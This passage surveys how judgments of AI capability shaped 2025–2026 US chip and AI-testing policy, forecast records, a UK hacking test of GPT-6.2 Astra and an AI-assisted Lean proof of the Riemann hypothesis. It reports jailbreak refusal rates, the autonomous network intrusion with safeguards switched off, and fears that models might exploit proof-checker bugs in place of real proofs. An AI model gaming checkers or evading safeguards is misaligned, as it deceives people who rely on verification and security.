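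The dates suggest that disappointment over GPT-5 did not cause this policy. The administration had dropped a broad limit on chip exports and announced the Emirates agreement in May 2025, then agreed to the H20 sales in July. Mowshowitz strongly opposed the sales, but he concluded in *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025) that GPT-5 was only "the latest talking point". Krishnan also had an argument that did not depend on AGI. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports him saying that American sales would take revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and slow their progress.

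### Chip exports and Mythos in 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Two months later, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defended the decision on the ground that AI progress had plateaued. It argued that strict controls might give the United States a permanent advantage if superintelligence were close and only the best chips could produce it. Otherwise, the controls would mainly reduce American companies' sales.

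The commentary came too late to have influenced the decision, but it stated the belief about AI that the policy depended on. Within weeks that belief looked wrong. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The commentary's other main argument, that Chinese companies were building good models despite the controls, did not depend on a plateau.

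The response to Mythos is the clearest case of a judgement about AI's ability changing American policy. Officials had decided that AI was more capable than they had assumed. On the first day of his second term, Trump had revoked an order by President Biden that required companies to share safety test results. After Mythos, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 120 companies access to the model instead of about 50, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, quotes the economic adviser Kevin Hassett as saying that officials might require developers to prove future models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". He named Mythos as the first model of concern.

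Mythos may have sped up this change rather than started it. A source told Axios that officials had begun planning how to test the government's own AI before Mythos appeared (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026).

The next reversal had little to do with doubt about AI. On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an order on AI testing about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post, telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary reviews could turn into compulsory licences, slow American developers and help China. These concerns are compatible with believing that AI is extremely capable. Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June.

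### The record of forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about technology and threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. For AI, it gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

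| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise would prove little, since an event with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 cases, but four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. The outcomes were not independent, because a general improvement in AI raises every score, but the chance of all four could still be no higher than that of the olympiad result alone. Both groups had clearly underestimated how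 fast AI would improve at such tests.

The same people had been too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than simply extending the current trend. People with more accurate short-run forecasts did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of existential risk, so we can't use their accuracy to judge whose estimates of that risk are right.

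Some forecasts of AI have also been much too high. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz estimated that six months later AI was writing about 40% of code, and only 20–25% of the code that went into finished products. AI does now write most of the code at leading AI companies, so Amodei was right about the direction of change but expected it too soon. The investor Jason Calacanis predicted that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers before 2030. When challenged, he said this would be reality in 2035 and well under way in 2030, without admitting that he had changed his prediction.

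In these cases, people underestimated what AI could do in a test and overestimated how quickly companies would put it to work. That fits the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" that adoption takes longer than invention. But the sample is small, and forecasts of ability can also be too high, as Herbert Simon's were in 1957.

The median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys taken a year apart, according to Sarma and colleagues. They recommend that governments prepare for several possible futures and agree in advance on signs that would lead them to change their plans, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own.

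### The costs of the two errors

Public bodies have repeatedly paid for predictive software that did not work. The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought a program that predicted where crimes would happen. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 of the program's 2018 predictions with crime reports and found that fewer than 100 had come true. Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state later reviewed about 22,000 accusations made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. By then it had seized some people's wages and tax refunds.

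The British think tank Chatham House advised governments in 2023 to weigh AI's failures more heavily than its successes when judging whether it is ready for use. It argued that the harms of tools such as predictive policing were well documented, while the benefits were often speculative. It also argued that some harms can't simply be offset by benefits, since a faster welfare office does not compensate someone it wrongly accuses of fraud. The people harmed by the errors often have little political power to object. Poor countries also risk diverting money from clean energy, sanitation or public health to unproven AI.

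Chatham House introduced the advice by saying that AI "is not actually intelligent". The advice does not depend on that premise, and the premise encourages people to treat current failures as permanent. Chatham House pointed out that driverless cars were not in large-scale use, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

The advice is much less useful for judging danger. An official who wants to use a program needs it to work nearly every time, while a criminal may need only one success. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Someone who looked only at the 95% failure rate might wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

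If people underestimate AI's hacking abilities, those abilities can arrive before safeguards are ready. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of forbidden requests for help with hacking when the requests were designed to get round its safeguards. Its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%, or all but about one in twelve. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had expected its hardest hacking test to hold "for a lot longer" than it did.

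A government can reasonably prepare for a danger it thinks is unlikely. Preparation that would prevent the whole loss is worth paying for whenever the probability of the loss multiplied by its size exceeds the cost. At a probability of 2.3%, the loss has to be at least about 43 times the cost of preparing, and at 8.6%, about 12 times. Cheap measures, such as testing models and fixing software, can therefore make sense even to a sceptic, but expensive ones, such as halting the release of useful models, need stronger evidence.

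### Laws that avoid the word "intelligence"

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition does not require anyone to decide whether a machine is intelligent. The word "infers" separates AI from ordinary software that only carries out rules written by people. A program like Michigan's could therefore fall outside the definition if it only applied fixed rules, even though it would do just as much harm, and other laws would have to protect people from it.

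The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. They must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model lacks them, and the European Commission can add other models based on evidence such as test results and number of users.

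This standard rises automatically as models improve, so lawmakers do not have to keep changing it. But it compares models with one another instead of naming a dangerous ability, so models well behind the leaders might not qualify even if such an ability became common among them. Newsom's objection to measuring models by the amount of computing also applies, though the Commission's power to add smaller models partly addresses it.

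The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to test one ability directly, hacking, by developing a secret set of tests and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models on the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

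### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published a detailed example of such a test in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the designers of many hacking exercises, Zero Energy's designers didn't plant a weakness to be found. They also reviewed the network's security beforehand, so a model had to discover its own way in.

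Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

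The result applies to particular conditions. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model extra access at the start. Even after twelve successes in a row, the true success rate under these conditions could be somewhat below 100%, because a model with a true rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. The test shows a serious ability, but it doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-defended company.

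A failure would have been harder to interpret, because poor instructions or unsuitable tools could have caused it. Testers can also look only for dangers they have thought of, and a hacking test doesn't show whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon or how often it would attack a network without being asked.

Governments also depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models. Gary McGraw, who heads an AI security non-profit, told Goldman he feared "the foxes might be asked to guard the chicken house". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, worried that the administration wanted to use evaluations as a political tool. The software specialist Rob van der Veer supported testing but warned that it does not make the surrounding system secure. A company that connects a model to its customer records still has to limit what the model can read and change, even if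 the model has passed every test.

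## Mathematics as a test set in advance, 2022 to 2026

It is hard to show that anyone has changed their standard for machine intelligence unless they wrote it down in advance. Gary Marcus wrote his down twice, as the terms of bets about AGI. Both lists include a mathematical task, and AI has since gone from school competitions to the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### The bets of 2022 and 2024

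In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet, on terms he had worked out with Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd test. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, listed five conditions and asked that AI meet at least three:

1. Watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are and what drives them.
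2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without just joining up existing libraries.
5. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the stake, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Musk had not answered when the article appeared.

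On 30 December 2024 Marcus found an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, kept four of the five conditions and dropped the cook, so that the bet would not depend on robots. They added six tasks:

- write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts
- master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
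- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize

The last three have to happen with little or no human involvement.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general ability. A panel of judges will decide, and ten unrelated systems with one skill each would not count.

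Marcus's standard changed little between the two bets, and the changes made it easier for machines to meet. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, a footnote limited it to papers that rely on theorems that are already in formal libraries or can be reached from them in a few pages. An AI has to convert 20 out of 20 such papers.

### Where the ten tasks stand

The judges will not rule until 2027 is over. gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as saying on 3 September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. On films, novels, biographies, legal briefs and software, this is the judgment of the person who set the tasks, though he also has a bet on the outcome. The forecasters had expected AI to pass the novel test early, and in January 2025 they put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 99%.

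On books and screenplays, Marcus has support from Mowshowitz (2026), who usually disagrees with him. In late November, Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* described breakthroughs everywhere but still called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing.

The video-game task is closer. With OpenAI's adapter, GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize reported that it did better than people on 96% of the levels. Marcus felt vindicated because the model wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each game, an approach he had urged for years. He still wanted to know how robust the ability was. Commercial games are bigger and often faster than these puzzles.

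The part of Marcus's September verdict about converting proofs into formal code was the first to go out of date. The day after he gave it, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London reported in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that an internal Anthropic model had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. The model took 11 days and produced 13.4 million lines of code. Buzzard had a £1 million grant to spend five years on part of the same job. He wrote that mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" from the result about the theorem, which nearly all of them already believed, but a great deal about what machines could now formalise. The task was much harder than formalising a typical paper under the amended rules, because the model also had to formalise a large body of background theory.

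One spectacular conversion still falls short of the required 20 out of 20. Buzzard noted in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that, of 290 results OpenAI released with code in October, about 38 came with code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and he suspected that it had published before the conversions were finished. The task looks within reach, and in January 2025 the forecasters gave it a 90% chance of success by 2030.

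That leaves scientific discovery, on which the events of 2026 bear most directly.

### From olympiad medals to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school pupils six problems worth 42 points in total. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, a gold-medal result recorded by the AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades predictions. The model read the problems in English and finished within the contest's time limit. In 2022 forecasters had thought a gold medal by 2025 very unlikely.

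Olympiad problems have known solutions, so a sceptic could still say that machines only rework what people have already found. That claim became harder to defend in 2026. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls the result "forced blowup", meaning that the equations for a fluid pushed by an outside force can break down after a finite time. People argued fiercely over how much credit human mathematicians deserved.

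On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers. It later retracted three because of a sign error, and none of the three had a computer-checkable proof. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or its failure rate. He was right that a list of successes cannot show how often a system fails. He wrote that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of proof-checking software "with no generality whatsoever".

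### What the Riemann hypothesis states

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If every whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1 ÷ ln x of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, there should be about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498, so the estimate is off by 129. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to n never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

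Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the primes. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point at which the function equals zero should lie on one line, where the first coordinate is ½. A zero away from the line would mean larger swings in the count of primes. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that by October 2026 AI had already proved that none of these zeros lies more than ⅜ from the line. Ignoring smaller factors, this weaker result allows an error of about 10²¹ in estimating the number of primes up to 10²⁴, compared with 10¹² under the full hypothesis.

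On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist from the Harvard Society of Fellows who now works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis and of a generalised version covering a family of related functions. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), he released a four-page note and a large amount of computer code, but no paper.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest sets an upper bound on certain sums over the primes, across intervals arbitrarily far out. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would eventually make such a sum exceed that bound, so there can't be one. The third uses the zeta function's mirror symmetry about the line to rule out zeros on the left.

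### How mathematicians checked the proof

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. An author, human or machine, writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against the rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on what the theorem is about, and a persuasive argument fails if any step is invalid.

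The kernel does not check whether the author stated the right theorem. Buzzard gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. The faulty version uses Lean's "natural numbers", which include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. Xena therefore recommends four checks, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the results a day after the announcement.

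1. *Is the statement right?* It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it there.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge proved with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers in different programming languages.

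The fourth check mattered more than it would have a year earlier. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people feared that a model might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. He had never seen a model try this unasked, but he had just written a new checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and it accepted this proof. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the results rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

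The code was too long for anyone to have read in full, with 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, about seven times as much as Mathlib. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that only one file contained comments. The final argument used only 6.6% of the code. The rest built tools, including whole theories that Mathlib had lacked. Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8%.

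On 25 November Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, over 99% fewer than the original, and the readable one has about 300,000. An ordinary computer can build the compact edition in an hour or two. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same theorems, and six kernels accepted it. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, compared with 250,000 for the original.

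### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The fullest account is Alpöge's own, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago for number systems built from polynomials. One such proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses an auxiliary function that equals zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repetition. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered the collaboration towards a similar situation in the real problem.

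From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His example is a step he expected to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. Claude proposed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each link standing in for one repetition. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links. He counted tens of such moments. His timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

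By this account, the human chose the direction and the model worked out much of how to get there. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so his account calls for some caution. But he describes specific steps, and he gives the model credit that a mathematician would normally want for himself.

Almost nobody expected it so soon. The Metaculus forecast was 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz warns that some forecasters had not updated their entries, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. When asked about the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks traders then overcorrected. On one market, the odds that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Clay problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week.

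### Deep Blue or move 37

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and compared it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which relied on special-purpose brute force and generalised to little else. He gave two main reasons not to read more into it. A gifted mathematician had guided the work for months, and the system could use Lean to check whether it was right, whereas medicine, business and robotics have nothing like it.

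Marcus did not change his standard here. Proving a famous theorem was never on either of his lists, and the discovery task had included the phrase "little or no human involvement" since 2024. The judges would have to decide whether a proof in pure mathematics counts as "Nobel-caliber", but Alpöge's part in this one would be a fair reason to say no. Marcus went too far when he asserted that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, since the evidence shows only that it didn't.

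Marcus's comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that people use for many other things. Marcus also stressed that the original proof relied on Mathlib, which people spent years building. It did, but it also added several times as much formal mathematics as Mathlib contains. He called 250,000 pages "hardly elegant", which was a fair criticism when he made it but no longer fair three days later.

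One merit of the ten tasks as a replacement test is that he published them in advance. But very few people, if any, could do eight of the ten. Most adults can follow a film, but hardly anyone can write a prize-winning novel. An AI that did seven might easily be more capable than any single human, and Brundage would still lose his $20,000.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with AlphaGo and suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the AlphaGo move that commentators first took for a mistake. The comparison fits Claude's chain of √X theta lifts well, since the chain surprised an expert and worked. Yates had not set a test beforehand, so he could not have changed one.

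He also expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". But a human was still choosing the direction, and the claim repeats the old reasoning about chess. Mathematics is extremely hard for people, but that alone doesn't make it a measure of everything else a mind can do.

### The warning sign

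Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, drew the most alarming conclusion. He wrote, in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, that the hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at that level is not weapons-grade, but the same production line may be able to enrich it further.

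The claim depends on people having said so on record, but his statement cites nobody. In an old thought experiment credited to Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. It illustrates the danger of giving a powerful machine a careless goal, and doesn't treat a proof as an alarm. The hypothesis was certainly the most famous open problem and so a natural marker, but its fame is weaker evidence that people used it as one than a written prediction would be.

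Yudkowsky's argument about selection is better. When AI solves a problem that mathematicians had singled out for more than a century, it is harder to suspect that the problem was solved only because it happened to be easy for machines. People could more easily suspect that when AI was solving one old problem after another.

Yudkowsky and Marcus both think the methods work best where a computer can check the answer. Marcus concludes that they will not spread far, because most work can't be checked this way, while Yudkowsky concludes that they will spread to AI research, which he thinks matters most, because researchers can test whether a change makes an AI system better. Which of them is right depends on how much of AI research a computer can check. It can check a benchmark score, but it is much less able to check the choice of which experiment to run. The Riemann proof doesn't settle their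 disagreement.

### Proofs that people can understand

De Toffoli and Duede object instead that a formal proof can be complete, and a machine can check it, without anyone learning why the theorem holds. They write that for most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and others could then study the proof and see for themselves that the theorem held. Ordinary proofs spread understanding even though they are full of gaps and small mistakes. De Toffoli and Duede therefore want a proof to be intelligible and shareable, and they put "proof" in quotation marks when a machine's output is neither.

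This complaint is 50 years old, so it was not invented for the occasion. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and had a computer work through them, a job far too long to check by hand. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting it changed what "proof" meant, because belief in the theorem now rested partly on something like an experiment.

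The mathematician William Thurston looked back on that quarrel in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics". He thought that few people had seriously doubted the theorem, and that people had wanted to understand it as well as know it was true. He later expressed this view as "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), an essay on AI published in April, seven months before the Riemann proof, opens with that sentence.

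So people demanded understanding of other people's computer proofs before they demanded it of Claude's. But Thurston distinguished truth from understanding, while De Toffoli and Duede's definition makes understanding part of what counts as a proof. This has the odd result that the same code could fail to be a proof in November and become one later, once somebody had explained it. It seems clearer to say that the hypothesis is proved and that mathematicians don't yet understand the proof. Aaronson takes roughly this position. He bet on the first day that the proof would stand, but he expects people to need years to reconstruct its ideas for themselves.

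They have started. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, though it still assumes thirteen of the steps without proof. In October, seven specialists in formal mathematics had warned in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that a rush to convert all of mathematics into code could do lasting damage if done badly. They also agreed that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems". Wanting mathematics that people can follow reflects a view about what mathematics is for, and doesn't require thinking that the machine is stupid.

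The Clay Mathematics Institute published the problem and its $1 million prize in 2000 without saying whether the winner had to be human. According to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, says it hasn't decided whether Alpöge should get the prize.
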